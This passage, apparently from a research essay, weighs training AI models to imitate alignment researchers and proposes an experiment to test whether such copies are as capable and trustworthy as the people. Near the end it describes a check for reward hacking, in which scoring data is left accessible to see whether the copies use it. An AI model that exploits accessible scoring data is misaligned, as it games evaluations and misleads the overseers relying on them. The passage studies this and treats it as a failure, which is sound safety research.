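Developers trained all of these systems with RL, so none is a pure imitator. Chen's agents also searched through many attempts for the highest score. These agents' success doesn't show that copies of researchers would do well, or that automated research would be as safe as the researchers. The failures in the other study don't count against imitation either, since RL on tasks with clear scores may have done little to improve the judgement those agents lacked. Imitators could share one of these agents' faults,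 though. Kirgis and colleagues suspect the agents managed their time badly because they had learnt from people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

### An experiment that would test the plan

A proper test would start with a base model that has had no RL training and train it only to imitate the working records of a few researchers up to a certain date. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and meeting records of a half-finished project whose outcome the model can't know, and comparing how the agents and people continue it. Developers could run this comparison with the imitator on, say, 20 unpublished alignment projects. Other researchers would get the same material and working time, and the original authors would grade all the continuations without knowing who had produced them.

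Several comparisons would test the objections directly:

- To see whether papers contain enough of the thinking, train a second imitator only on the same researchers' finished papers.
- To measure drift, let one copy work for 121 hours, and compare it with a tree of 121 copies working for an hour each.
- To look for shared blind spots, plant the same error in a project and count how many of 20 copies miss it, compared with 20 different researchers.
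- To find out what RL adds, give the same base model RL on research tasks and repeat everything.

The graders should also look at how each system behaved, because the plan relies on the copies being as trustworthy as the people. In some projects, the experimenters could leave the scoring data where anyone could open it. If the researchers almost never used it but their copies used it in one run in 50, the copies would not be safe substitutes, however good their papers were.
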